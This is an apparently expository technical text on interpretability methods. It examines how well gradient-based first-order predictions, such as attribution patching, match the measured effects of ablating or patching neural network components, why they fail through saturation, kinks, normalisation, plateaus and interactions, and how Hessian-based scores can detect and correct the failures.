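To check how accurate first-order predictions are, researchers predict the effect of changing each of many components, make the changes, and compare the predicted effects with the measured ones. Removing the components that a gradient method selects shows whether the selection is useful, but not how accurate the predicted effects were.

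### Running the comparison

The usual test uses pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name, and a metric, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. The experimenter runs the network on both prompts and records the activations. One backward pass on the first prompt then gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every component. In attribution patching, the first-order prediction is a component's gradient multiplied by the difference between its two values. To measure the real effect, the experimenter uses activation patching, which runs the first prompt again with that component set to its value from the second prompt.

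Predicting the effects of all components together takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, while measuring them takes another forward pass for every component. Sarkar and Deka worked with 16,384 autoencoder features and 200 texts, so measuring every feature on every text would have taken about 3.3 million forward passes. Researchers therefore usually check a sample of components or use a small model.

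### Rank correlation, R squared and the top of the list

Suppose a test on five components gives these results.

| Component | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Measured effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 100 |

R squared is the share of the variance in the measured effects that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains. Here it is 0.997, because component E accounts for nearly all the variance. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the components. Here it is exactly 0, because the prediction correctly ranks E first but reverses the order of the other four.

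A high rank correlation can also hide a serious error. If a prediction ranks 1,000 components correctly but places the most important one in the middle, the rank correlation is still above 0.998. Someone who plans to study only the top ten components should therefore check those separately. Neither Pearson nor rank correlation detects an error of scale. If every prediction is twice the measured effect, both correlations equal 1, and the error shows up only in the slope of the fitted line or the average error.

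The measures diverge on real networks too. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other language models. One experiment compared the direct contribution of each of 64 components to the score with the effect of patching that component. For one pair of answers, the ordinary correlation was 0.42 (an R squared of 0.18), but the rank correlation was only 0.125. The paper attributes such gaps to single extreme components. The contributions left out each component's effects through later layers, so they were not full gradients.

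### Poor estimates that still find circuits

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, made an early comparison of first-order predictions with measured effects. They studied edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. Patching an edge changes only what the later component receives from the earlier one. They checked the predictions' accuracy on a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions, where patching the edges one by one was computationally feasible.

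The R squared between the effects predicted by attribution patching and the measured effects was 0.27, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations. An R squared of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the measured and predicted effects must have had almost the same standard deviation. Noisy predictions on the right overall scale would produce the same slope. Syed and colleagues interpreted the slope as evidence that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but it doesn't show that a typical prediction was too large by that factor.

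The evidence of exaggeration is better for a few edges with very large predictions. Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation on these edges from its original value to its replacement. The metric changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope overestimated the total change. Part of this exaggeration may come from choosing edges with large predictions, because the largest predictions in a noisy list tend to be overestimates.

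Despite these errors, the predictions were good at finding circuits, the sets of edges that a model uses for a task. Syed and colleagues ranked the edges by the absolute value of the prediction and compared the top of the list, at every possible cut-off, with circuits that other researchers had identified. The three tasks were completing documentation, choosing the correct name from two and completing a range of years. Attribution patching did best on two tasks, but an automated search that tests edges by activation patching did better on the third.

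Inaccurate estimates can still identify a circuit, as long as edges inside the circuit score higher than edges outside it. In the task with two names, only six edges outside the known circuit had a predicted effect larger than 0.25 in either direction. The best results on the documentation task came from using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running the slower search on the rest. Syed and colleagues caution that the published circuits are imperfect, so an edge counted as a mistake may belong to the circuit.

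They avoided KL divergence as a metric because, as shown earlier, its first-order prediction is zero for every change to the unmodified network.

### Agreement falls as the change grows

In the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂², the slope along x₂ is 1 at x₂ = 1. If we lower x₂ by 0.1, the first-order prediction is −0.1 and the true change is −0.095. If we lower it by 2, the prediction is −2 but the true change is zero, because f has the same value at x₂ = −1 and x₂ = 1.

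*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested first-order predictions in GPT-2 by adding random vectors of different lengths to its activations and measuring the change in next-word loss. The rank correlation between the first-order term and the measured change in loss was highest for short vectors and in later layers. The paper describes the first-order term as a strong predictor for changes of moderate size.

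They also compared the prediction with a simpler one, the length of the added vector. This comparison is useful because larger changes have larger effects, so a prediction could do well just by tracking size. Lengths varied by a factor of about 14 within each group of vectors, yet length alone predicted the effect poorly. The effect of a change could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction.

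These results apply only indirectly to ablation, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient (in 768 dimensions, their typical cosine similarity is about 0.04). An experimenter usually ablates a direction that the network is likely to use, and the slope along it may be much steeper. From layer 3 onwards, Olmo and colleagues found steeper slopes towards other real activations than along random directions, even when the random directions had the same covariance as the activations. A steeper slope makes the first-order term larger, but the prediction improves only if the curvature, which they didn't measure, doesn't grow as much.

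Olmo and colleagues then used the first-order term to train sparse autoencoders. The standard type they modified keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, choosing those with the largest values. Theirs also favours features whose removal would change the loss most, according to the gradient. When GPT-2 ran on the reconstructed activations, its loss rose slightly less than with the standard type. Adding one of the new features to an activation raised the probability of the words associated with it, on average by more than five times as much as adding a feature from the standard type. The gradients contained useful information about changes as small as a typical reconstruction error, which is near the lower end of the sizes they tested.

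### Agreement at the top and bottom of the list

A single autoencoder feature is usually a small part of an activation, so a first-order prediction should work well for it. Sarkar and Deka tested this on 1,000 random features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They scored each feature by the average size of its value times the slope, then compared the scores with the effects of exact patching. The rank correlation was 0.838, with a 95 percent interval from 0.819 to 0.856. It was above 0.95 among the top 5 percent of features by score, about 50 features.

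Narrowing the range of scores normally lowers a correlation. Since it rose here, most of the disagreement must be among features with low scores. Some of that disagreement may come from the measurements. Sarkar and Deka ran the model in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, so the measured effect of a weak feature could be mostly rounding error.

Predictions can overestimate the largest effects and still rank them correctly, so the high correlation at the top is consistent with the exaggerated predictions that Syed and colleagues found for some of the highest-scoring edges. The two results also involve changes of different sizes, because an edge can carry the entire output of an attention head.

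Two of Sarkar and Deka's other checks are weaker evidence than they appear. For example, they report an agreement of 0.98 on which features pass their threshold, but only 2 percent of features pass. If the exact effects also put 2 percent of features over the threshold, two unrelated lists would agree on about 96 percent of features by chance.

The other check used 56 features that Marks and colleagues had identified as the circuit for matching verbs to their subjects in Pythia-70m, a very small language model. The highest-scoring 1 percent of all features included 24 of the 56, the top 2 percent 43, and the top 5 percent 55. But the top 5 percent contains 1,639 features, so about 97 percent of them were not in the circuit. Marks and colleagues had also used gradient-based estimates to find the circuit, so the check mainly compares one first-order method with another. A ranking from one dataset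 can also be nearly useless for another. When Sarkar and Deka computed the scores on general text instead of sentences from the task, they recovered only 4 percent of the circuit.

### Patching, zero ablation and mean ablation

Sarkar and Deka's scores agreed much less well with ablation than with patching.

| Measured intervention | Number of features | Rank correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
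| Exact patching | 1,000 | 0.838 | 0.819 to 0.856 |
| Zero ablation | Not reported | 0.36 | About 0.09 to 0.58 if there were 50 features |
| Mean ablation | Not reported | 0.19 | About −0.09 to 0.45 if there were 50 features |

The figure of 50 features is inferred from the p-value of 0.01 reported for zero ablation. With 1,000 features, a correlation of 0.36 would have a far smaller p-value. The interval reported for mean ablation includes zero, which implies a sample of at most roughly 100 features. With so few features, the difference between 0.36 and 0.19 could easily be chance. The gap between either value and 0.838 is too large to be chance, unless the features in the ablation tests were unusual.

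Sarkar and Deka don't explain the drop. For mean ablation, one likely reason is that the score multiplies the slope by the feature's full value, which is the amount zero ablation removes, while mean ablation changes the feature only by its distance from the mean.

The low correlation with zero ablation is harder to explain, because the score is designed to predict that change. The harm that Li and Janson call spoofing is an unlikely cause, since most autoencoder features are inactive on most inputs and zero is their usual value. It is also unclear how the patching test differed from zero ablation, because Sarkar and Deka label the 0.838 a correlation with "exact-ablation" on the data page for these experiments, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Layers*. If both tests set the features to zero, curvature can't explain the gap, because it would have affected both in the same way.

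Two differences in procedure could still explain it. Sarkar and Deka may have chosen the features for the ablation tests from a narrower range of scores, which would lower the correlation. Or they may have ablated each feature at every word but computed the gradients only at the last word of each text. Their use of KL divergence as the metric may add a further difficulty, because it means the gradient can't come from the unmodified run, and their formula for the feature score doesn't specify which run they used.

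The type of ablation can also change which component appears to matter. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment that ablated the attention heads in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B one at a time to find which head drives a feature active on repeated pairs of words. Zero and mean ablation pointed to different heads. No single prediction can match both results, so a test is informative only if the prediction and the measurement use the same replacement value.

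### Scoring weights by both methods

There is no dispute about the replacement value when an experimenter sets a weight to zero. Shi and colleagues found that they could use either first-order scores or real ablation to identify weights that preserve one arithmetic rule but impair the others. They used 30 trained networks for each score and considered at most the top quarter of the weights in each matrix.

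The subnetworks selected by each score have similar accuracy, but the scores could still rank many individual weights differently. Shi and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two scores.

Some agreement between the predicted and measured scores was likely. The training penalty pushes most weights close to zero, so removing one is usually a small change, and a weight's size affects both scores. But a weight has the same size for all five rules, so size alone can't identify the weights that matter for one rule, and the slopes must have contributed.

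Shi and colleagues also prove that the two scores select the same weights if removing a weight changes the output almost linearly, there is a clear gap between the effects of the weights that matter and those that don't, and the selection threshold falls inside this gap. They note that taking the top quarter of weights doesn't guarantee that the threshold falls there.

Each score estimates the effect of removing one weight, but their test of the subnetworks removes at least three quarters of the weights together. Shi and colleagues warn that this can change the activations so much that estimates for single weights no longer apply. The test therefore shows that both scores are useful for selecting weights, but it doesn't measure the error of the first-order prediction. A direct comparison would have taken little time, because computing the ablation scores for all 194,700 weights took an average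 of about 13 seconds per network in three networks of the same size.

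## What makes the first-order prediction fail?

The first-order prediction multiplies the step by the slope at the starting point. The true change is the step times the average slope along the path, so for a step of length t along v,

prediction − true change = t × (starting slope − average slope along the path).

The prediction is too large if the function flattens out along the path, as it was for x₂ in the running example, and too small if the function becomes steeper. When it is too small, an important component can get a score near zero. Several parts of a network can change the slope in these ways.

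### Saturated attention

An attention head compares the current word with each earlier word by taking the dot product of the current word's query vector and the earlier word's key vector. Softmax turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1, and the weights determine how much information the head copies from each word.

If only one score changes, its weight w follows an S-shaped curve with slope w(1 − w), which is almost zero when w is close to 0 or 1. For a word that starts with a weight of 0.001, the slope is about 0.001.

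| Increase in score | Predicted weight | True weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.129 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.957 |

The weight reaches one half when the score has risen by log((1 − w)/w), which is about log(1/w) for small w and 6.9 here. The same happens in reverse to a weight of 0.999. If its score falls by 10, the weight drops to 0.043, but the first-order prediction is a drop of 0.01, to 0.989.

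Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found such errors in the language model Pythia-12B. They ranked its components by the effect that attribution patching predicted and by the effect they measured with activation patching. Many components with a large measured effect but a low predicted rank were queries or keys, and patching many of these changed an attention weight substantially. When they recomputed the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the network, far fewer important queries and keys had low predicted ranks, which supports saturation as the cause.

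Attention can also make a prediction too large. At a weight of 0.5 the slope is 0.25, so a first-order estimate predicts that raising the score by 10 will add 2.5 to the weight, but a weight can't exceed 1. This error does less harm in a search than a false prediction of zero. Researchers who check the highest-ranked components by real patching will discover an exaggerated effect, but they may never check a component that was predicted to have none.

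Tanyel and Ayvaz used the log(1/w) threshold to explain how patching one direction can open a path that patching the whole activation leaves closed. Let a be the gradient of the attention score and Δ the difference between the two activations. To first order, patching the whole activation changes the score by a·Δ, while patching along the best single direction changes it by ½(a·Δ + ‖a‖‖Δ‖). The second change can be large even if a·Δ is zero, in which case the best direction is a mixture like that of h₁ and h₂ in the three-unit network. Patching along it can then raise an attention weight from 0.001 to one half if ‖a‖‖Δ‖ is at least about 13.8.

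In 4,894 of 18,221 tested combinations of task, layer and word position across six small language models, a direction trained by distributed alignment search had a larger effect than first-order theory allows for any single direction. Holding all later attention weights at their original values removed 85 percent of the trained directions' effect in these cases. The first-order prediction was much more accurate for untrained directions, whose median effects were 0.96 to 1.03 times the predicted size. Training for a large effect favours directions whose effect the prediction underestimates, so the prediction's accuracy on untrained directions doesn't carry over to trained ones.

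The threshold formula was less useful for prediction. It was no better than simple measures, such as the original attention weight, at ranking places by how much of the effect depended on attention. The formula covers only the first layer that reads the patched activation, and the largest rise in attention often came in a later layer.

Saturation can occur at the output too. Gemma-2 passes its logits through a function that flattens large values. The largest effect Tanyel and Ayvaz found for a single direction exceeded the first-order maximum in 47 of 71 tasks with this function in place, and in none after they removed it.

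### Kinks in ReLU networks

A network built only from weight matrices and ReLU units is piecewise linear. If no unit switches on or off along the path, the first-order prediction of a logit is exact for a step of any length, so all the error comes from units switching. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion does not change the prediction, because the Hessian of the logits is zero inside every linear piece.

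For example, suppose a unit computes max(x, 0). If x falls from 1 to −2, the change predicted from the slope at 1 is −3, but the output changes by only −1. If x rises from −1 to 2, the predicted change is 0, but the output rises by 2. The true output is above the prediction in both cases because the function bends upward. If the next layer gives the unit a negative weight, the error changes sign, so the errors of many units can partly cancel.

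Many small kinks together behave like curvature. The average of 1,000 units max(x − c, 0), with thresholds c evenly spaced between 0 and 1, is almost exactly x²/2 on that interval. Its second derivative is zero at nearly every point, but its slope still rises from 0 to 1, as the slope of x²/2 does. A computed Hessian of zero is therefore no evidence that the first-order prediction is accurate.

The loss of a ReLU classifier has curvature because softmax and the logarithm are smooth. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives the Hessian of this loss with respect to the input. Within a linear piece of the network, the Hessian is JᵀFJ, the Fisher version of gradient covariance for a single image.

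They wanted to know when this Hessian changes which pixels appear important. Their method finds the change to the image that most increases the approximated loss, with a penalty on large changes. They proved that the Hessian hardly affects the direction of this change if the classifier is confident and there are many classes. The proof assumes that the wrong classes have equal probabilities. The Hessian with respect to the logits then has a leading eigenvalue about c times as large as each of the others, where c is the number of classes, and the corresponding eigenvector is parallel to the gradient of the loss. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the directions computed with and without the Hessian were nearly the same when the classifier was confident and differed substantially when it was not.

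The theorem does not constrain the size of the effect. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, and an ablation lowers the difference between the two logits by 10. The loss rises by 3.14, but the first-order prediction is 0.01, and adding the Hessian term raises it only to 0.06. Both predictions are too small because the loss of a confident classifier is saturated, so its slope and curvature at the starting point are close to zero.

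### Normalisation

Transformers usually divide the residual stream by a measure of its length before each attention layer and each fully connected layer. Removing one component shortens the vector, so dividing by the smaller length makes the remaining components larger.

At r = (3, 1), the second coordinate of the normalised vector, r₂/‖r‖, is 0.316. Removing r₁ leaves (0, 1) and raises this coordinate to 1. The slope with respect to r₁ at the starting point is −r₁r₂/‖r‖³ = −0.095, so the first-order prediction for a step of −3 is a rise of 0.285, less than half of the true rise of 0.684.

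The sign of the error depends on how much of the vector we remove. If the removed component accounts for a share s of the vector's squared length, the other coordinates grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − s), while the first-order prediction is 1 + s.

| Share of squared length removed | Predicted growth of the rest | True growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | 216% |

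The prediction is too large for shares below about 62 percent and too small above that. For a small component, the prediction is about twice the true growth, because the slope falls to zero as the component is removed, as it does for x₂ in the running example. The absolute error is still tiny, because the growth is tiny.

The first-order prediction always underestimates the fall in the removed component itself. In the example, r₁/‖r‖ falls from 0.949 to 0, but the predicted fall is only 0.095. In general, the predicted fall is 1 − s times the true fall. If one direction dominates the residual stream, the normalised vector barely responds to a small change in that direction's component, so a gradient will understate the direction's importance.

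Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, worked out how such an ablation affects the fully connected layer that follows. The derivation uses root-mean-square normalisation, which multiplies r by ρ = 1/√(‖r‖²/d + ε) and then by a learned scale for each of the d coordinates. Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The Jacobian of this operation is

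ρ diag(γ) (I − (ρ²/d) r rᵀ),

where γ lists the learned scales. A small change perpendicular to r passes through with the factor ρ and the scales, while a change along r almost disappears.

Let g stand for the normalisation and the fully connected layer together, and let η be what an attention head adds to the residual stream. Ablating the head changes the layer's output by

g(r − η) − g(r) = −Dg(r)η − R, with ‖R‖ ≤ Λ‖η‖²,

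where Dg is the Jacobian of g, and Λ limits how quickly that Jacobian can change between r and r − η. A backward pass includes the first term, so R is the error. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais gives a formula for Λ that uses only the layer's weights and the normalisation scales, so an experimenter can calculate a limit without running any data. The actual error may be much smaller, because this Λ has to cover the worst case.

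### Plateaus around real activations

The effects of saturation, kinks and normalisation combine over many layers. Experiments on GPT-2 suggest that one result is a plateau around each activation the model produces, a region where changes to the activation have little effect on the output.

In an interim research report on these plateaus, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence from the original prediction barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution showed no such plateau.

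Part of the flatness comes from measuring the effect with KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small change. Even without a plateau, a rotation of 10 degrees should have only about a sixteenth of the effect of a rotation of 40 degrees. The contrast with artificial activations is better evidence of plateaus, because the same measure applies to both. The plateaus also aren't completely flat. In later experiments on GPT-2, Daniel Lee (2024) found that the distance between the changed and unchanged activations in layer 11 grew in proportion to the size of a small change in layer 6. The gradient on a plateau therefore still contains information, but only about the plateau, so an ablation that moves the activation beyond the edge can have a much larger effect than the gradient predicts.

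*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that these regions are absent in untrained models and that their edges become sharper with training and with model size. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's typically crosses only one edge, although hundreds or thousands of units inside the network switch on or off along the way. Most of the kinks created by this switching therefore have little effect on the output, and the number of kinks on a path would be a poor estimate of the first-order prediction's error.

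Heimersheim also reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to some directions than to others. Moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards an artificial one drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. This suggested that the model responds more strongly to directions that correspond to features it uses.

Lee and Heimersheim revised this conclusion in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). A step from one activation towards another adds the second and subtracts the first, so every direction in the original comparison removed part of the starting activation. They replaced these directions with differences between two other activations, either both real or both artificial. Across about 2 million word positions, the new directions had smaller effects on the output, and the gap between real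 and artificial ones almost disappeared. Heimersheim added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the result. The steeper slopes that Olmo and colleagues found towards other real activations may partly have the same explanation.

The correction matters for ablation, which also removes part of the starting activation. If such removals have unusually large effects, tests that add random vectors may make the first-order prediction of ablation look more accurate than it is.

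A replacement built from plausible parts may also lie outside the usual plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports less pronounced plateaus around sums of directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary than around real activations. If one ablation moves an activation to such a point, the slopes measured at the original activation may no longer predict the effect of a second ablation.

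### Are the plateaus shaped like ellipsoids?

If sensitivity depends on direction only through a matrix such as G, the edge of a plateau should be an ellipsoid. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair of directions, they measured how far they had to rotate an activation along each direction, and along mixtures of the two, before its effect on a late layer passed a threshold. They then fitted the curve

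|a|^p + |b|^p = 1,

where a and b are the distances moved along the two directions, each divided by the distance that reaches the threshold on its own. With p = 2 the curve is an ellipse in the original units. A larger p means that the model tolerates mixtures better than an ellipse would imply.

In Gemma-2-9B, random directions had a median p of 2.02 and principal components had a median of 1.97. Concept directions, which run between prompts that differ in one concept such as gender or language, had a median of 2.30. Their average p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers varied the model, the layer, the effect measure and other settings.

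An exponent of p = 2.3 is a small departure from an ellipse. Along an equal mixture of two directions, the threshold is about 5 percent farther away than it would be with p = 2. The true departure may be larger, because a concept direction may only roughly match the model's own feature. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the exact feature directions, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity with them was about 0.8. With p = 3, the threshold along an equal mixture is about 12 percent farther away than with p = 2.

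Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as a sign of error correction, in which later layers suppress small mixtures of many features but let individual features through. They concede that plateaus could have other causes, such as general robustness learned in training. Under either explanation, no matrix can reproduce the measured edge exactly, although G may still be a good approximation for most purposes.

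### Removing components together

The function f(x) = x₁x₂ has gradient (1, 1) at the point (1, 1). According to the first-order prediction, setting either coordinate to zero should lower the output by 1, and it does. Setting both to zero should lower it by 2, but the output falls by only 1, because once one coordinate is zero, the other has no effect.

The first-order prediction for removing two components is always the sum of the predictions for removing each one, so it can't represent such interactions. Let φ(s, t) be the output after we remove a share s of the first component and a share t of the second. The joint effect is the sum of the two single effects plus an interaction term, the integral of the mixed second derivative ∂²φ/∂s∂t over s and t from 0 to 1. In the example, φ = (1 − s)(1 − t), so the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the joint effect is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. *Cross-Layer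 Interaction* uses an integral of this kind for ablations in two different layers. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Khemais measured a nonzero interaction in three of five versions of the task of completing a sentence with the correct name.

Redundant components cause the opposite error. Let f(x) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), again at (1, 1). Either coordinate is enough to keep the output at 1, so removing one changes nothing. The gradient is zero, so the first-order prediction is zero for any removal. This is correct for removing either coordinate alone, but removing both changes the output by −1. An experimenter who discards all components with small scores could therefore discard every copy of something the network needs.

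Components can also appear redundant when their effects add up perfectly, if the experimenter only measures whether the answer changes. Khemais gives a case in which a network chooses between two answers by the sign of a score. Suppose the score is −1, and three components each contribute −½ to it but would each contribute 1 on the other input of the pair. Ablating one component raises the score to −½ without changing the answer, while ablating all three raises it to +½ and flips the answer. Patching one component from the other input raises the score by 1.5, which also flips the answer. The first-order prediction of the score is exact in every case, and the single ablations seem harmless only because the experimenter counts changed answers.

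To test interactions in trained networks, Khemais used small transformers that look up a symbol in a list. A marker indicates whether the symbol is written plainly or in code. In one network, ablating part of a single attention head caused the network to decode 93 percent of plain symbols by mistake, while it still handled 96 percent of coded ones correctly. When Khemais also ablated part of the fully connected layer in the same block, the network handled nearly all plain symbols correctly again but treated 98 percent of coded ones as if they were plain.

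This reversal doesn't by itself prove an interaction, since two effects of opposite sign could add up to the same result. Khemais therefore compared 39 ablations with a prediction that treats the components as independent. For some ablations, the largest gap between the two exceeded 10 logits, while typical decision scores were about 4 to 8.5 logits. The larger the gap, the less often the prediction gave the right answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Khemais had found an apparent cut-off between reliable and unreliable predictions in the first 14 ablations, but it did not hold for the other 25.

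These gaps are probably larger than a gradient's errors would be, because the independent prediction keeps the fully connected layer's output fixed when the head changes, whereas a gradient includes the layer's first-order response.

### Later layers that compensate

Ablating an early component changes the input of every later layer, and the later layers may compensate for part of what was removed. The first-order prediction can still be correct when they do. Suppose a component adds x to the output, and a later layer reads x and subtracts 0.7x. Removing the component lowers the output by 0.3x. The backward pass also runs through the later layer, so the slope is 0.3 and the first-order prediction is exact.

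A backup component that is inactive until the ablation does cause an error. Let

f(x) = x + max(1 − x, 0)

at x = 2. The second term is the backup, which is off and has a slope of zero. The prediction for removing x is −2, but the backup switches on and supplies 1, so the output falls only by 1. Here compensation is a special case of a kink, and the prediction is too large.

Khemais cites evidence that other components, including dormant ones, can compensate for an ablation. In the Hydra effect, later layers of a language model change their behaviour after an attention layer is ablated and partly repair the damage. Gong and colleagues found in nine models that backup components that become active only after an ablation distort first-order importance scores.

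*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes a related experiment that added a vector to the residual stream and followed the change through the later layers. The disturbed activations gradually became more similar to the undisturbed ones, and the change along the added vector shrank exponentially. The later layers therefore counteracted the change. But if they reduce disturbances of every size by the same percentage, the gradient already accounts for the reduction. Repeating the experiment with vectors of different lengths would show how much of the reduction a first-order prediction misses.

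Nearly complete compensation also makes predictions sensitive to small errors. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, a net effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the second part by 5 percent, the predicted net effect is 0.025, which is 20 times too small. Kramár and colleagues identified this as a separate cause of missed components. They examined the three most serious cases that their correction for cancellation had fixed. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

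### When is the estimate safe?

For a smooth function, the error of the first-order prediction is at most ½Kt², where t is the length of the step and K is the largest absolute curvature along the path. As a share of the prediction, this bound is K|t|/(2|g|), where g is the starting slope. For x₂ = 2 in the running example, K is 1 and g is 2, so a step of 0.4 towards zero gives an error of at most 10 percent. Removing the whole component raises the bound to 50 percent. How small a step must be therefore depends on the slope and the curvature, so a step length that gives an accurate prediction along one direction can be far too long along another.

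The first-order prediction needs the curvature to be low along the entire path. An attention weight of 0.001, as a function of its score, has almost no curvature at the start but bends sharply once the score has risen by 5 or 6. At a kink the curvature isn't defined, and the error depends on how much the slope changes there. The experimenter also has to consider the whole network, since most of the bending may happen in later layers.

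The first-order estimate is more reliable for one direction than for several. Ten directions form 45 pairs, and each pair may interact, so the sum of ten accurate predictions can still be wrong about their joint effect. Removing all ten in a single run measures that effect directly.

Finally, the replacement should be a value that the component takes in the data together with the rest of the activation. This reduces the risk of what Li and Janson call spoofing, but the first-order prediction can still fail along the path to that value, as in the earlier example of a tanh curve with a cluster of data on either side.

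## How can a failing prediction be detected and corrected?

A first-order prediction fails when the slope changes between the starting point and the replacement value. The Hessian H describes how the slope changes near the starting point, so it can help detect a failure before anyone runs the ablation. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use the Hessian to score how reliable each prediction is and to correct the ones that fail.

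### A score for unreliable predictions

Let d be the change that an ablation or patch makes to the activation. The first-order prediction is ∇f·d, and the next term in the Taylor expansion is ½dᵀHd. Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares their sizes:

score = |dᵀHd| / (2|∇f·d|).

A low score suggests an accurate prediction, while a score of 1 means that the omitted term is as large as the prediction. In the running example, removing x₂ from a point where x₂ = 2 gives a prediction of −4 and a score of 0.5. The true change is −2, so the error is half the prediction. This matches the score exactly because f is quadratic. For other smooth functions, the score leaves out a remainder of at most L‖d‖³/6, where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path.

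In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, H has almost 17 million entries, but computing the score requires only the vector Hd. One backward pass gives ∇f. With d held fixed, ∇f·d is a single number that depends on x, and a second backward pass gives its gradient, Hd. On Pythia-410M this took 2.8 times as long as the first-order prediction alone.

It is important that the second backward pass runs through all the later layers. Using only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function would take less computation, but Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times this local curvature in three families of models, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting predictions with the local curvature produced errors above 750 percent, which was worse than no correction.

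### One correction step or several

The simplest correction adds ½dᵀHd to the first-order prediction, but the result can still fall far short when the function is nearly flat at the starting point. For example, if a word has an attention weight of 0.001 and its attention score rises by 7, its true new weight is 0.523. The first-order prediction is 0.008, and the correction raises it only to 0.032. The reliability score is 3.5, which correctly indicates that the first-order prediction is unreliable.

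Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps, computes the slope and curvature at the start of each one, and adds up the results. With five steps, the predicted attention weight is 0.512. The bound on each step's remainder is K³ times smaller than the bound for a single full step, and there are K steps, so the bound on the total error falls as 1/K².

They tested this on attention heads, using activation patching as the standard. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. The last column is for integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path.

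| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, completing facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Not run |

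On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, because the patch moved the activations too far for the curvature at the starting point to be useful. Five steps removed this added error but left most of the original error. Most of the error also remained on the factual tasks.

This remaining error should approach zero as the number of points grows, because the average slope along the path, multiplied by the change, equals the true effect. But on Pythia-410M, the error of integrated gradients was 17.26 percent with 10 points and 18.47 percent with 35. On Gemma's factual task, the two methods agree closely with each other but not with the measurement. Much of this error probably comes from something other than curvature along the path, such as a difference between the change assumed in the estimate and the change made in the measurement.

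### How well does the alarm work?

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 predictions for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M and counted a prediction as bad if its error exceeded 50 percent. A randomly chosen bad prediction had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70 percent of the time. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of all predictions, including 89 percent of the bad ones, but only 36 percent of the flagged predictions were bad. These figures imply that about 3 percent of the unflagged predictions were bad, compared with 16 percent overall, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

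Most of the mistakes involved tiny effects, for which a large relative error matters little. When Zhang and Wang sorted components into quarters by the size of their measured effect, a bad prediction had a higher score than a good one more than 97 percent of the time in every quarter except the lowest.

The reliability score can flag a large underestimate, as it did for one attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words. The head had the seventh-largest measured effect in the name task, 0.765, but the first-order prediction was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. A one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th.

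In the same task, correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 achieved 97 percent of the full improvement with 28 percent of the computation. A threshold of 0.3 saved more computation but lost much of the improvement. In three other models, it flagged between 7 and 19 percent of components, and correcting those reduced the median error by 10 to 30 percent. Correcting every attention head in those models reduced it by 72 to 90 percent.

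However, the score already contains dᵀHd, the only new quantity the one-step correction needs. Once the score has been computed for every component, every prediction can be corrected with no extra computation. Selecting components saves work only if the flagged ones go to a method that takes more compute, such as the multi-step correction or a real ablation.

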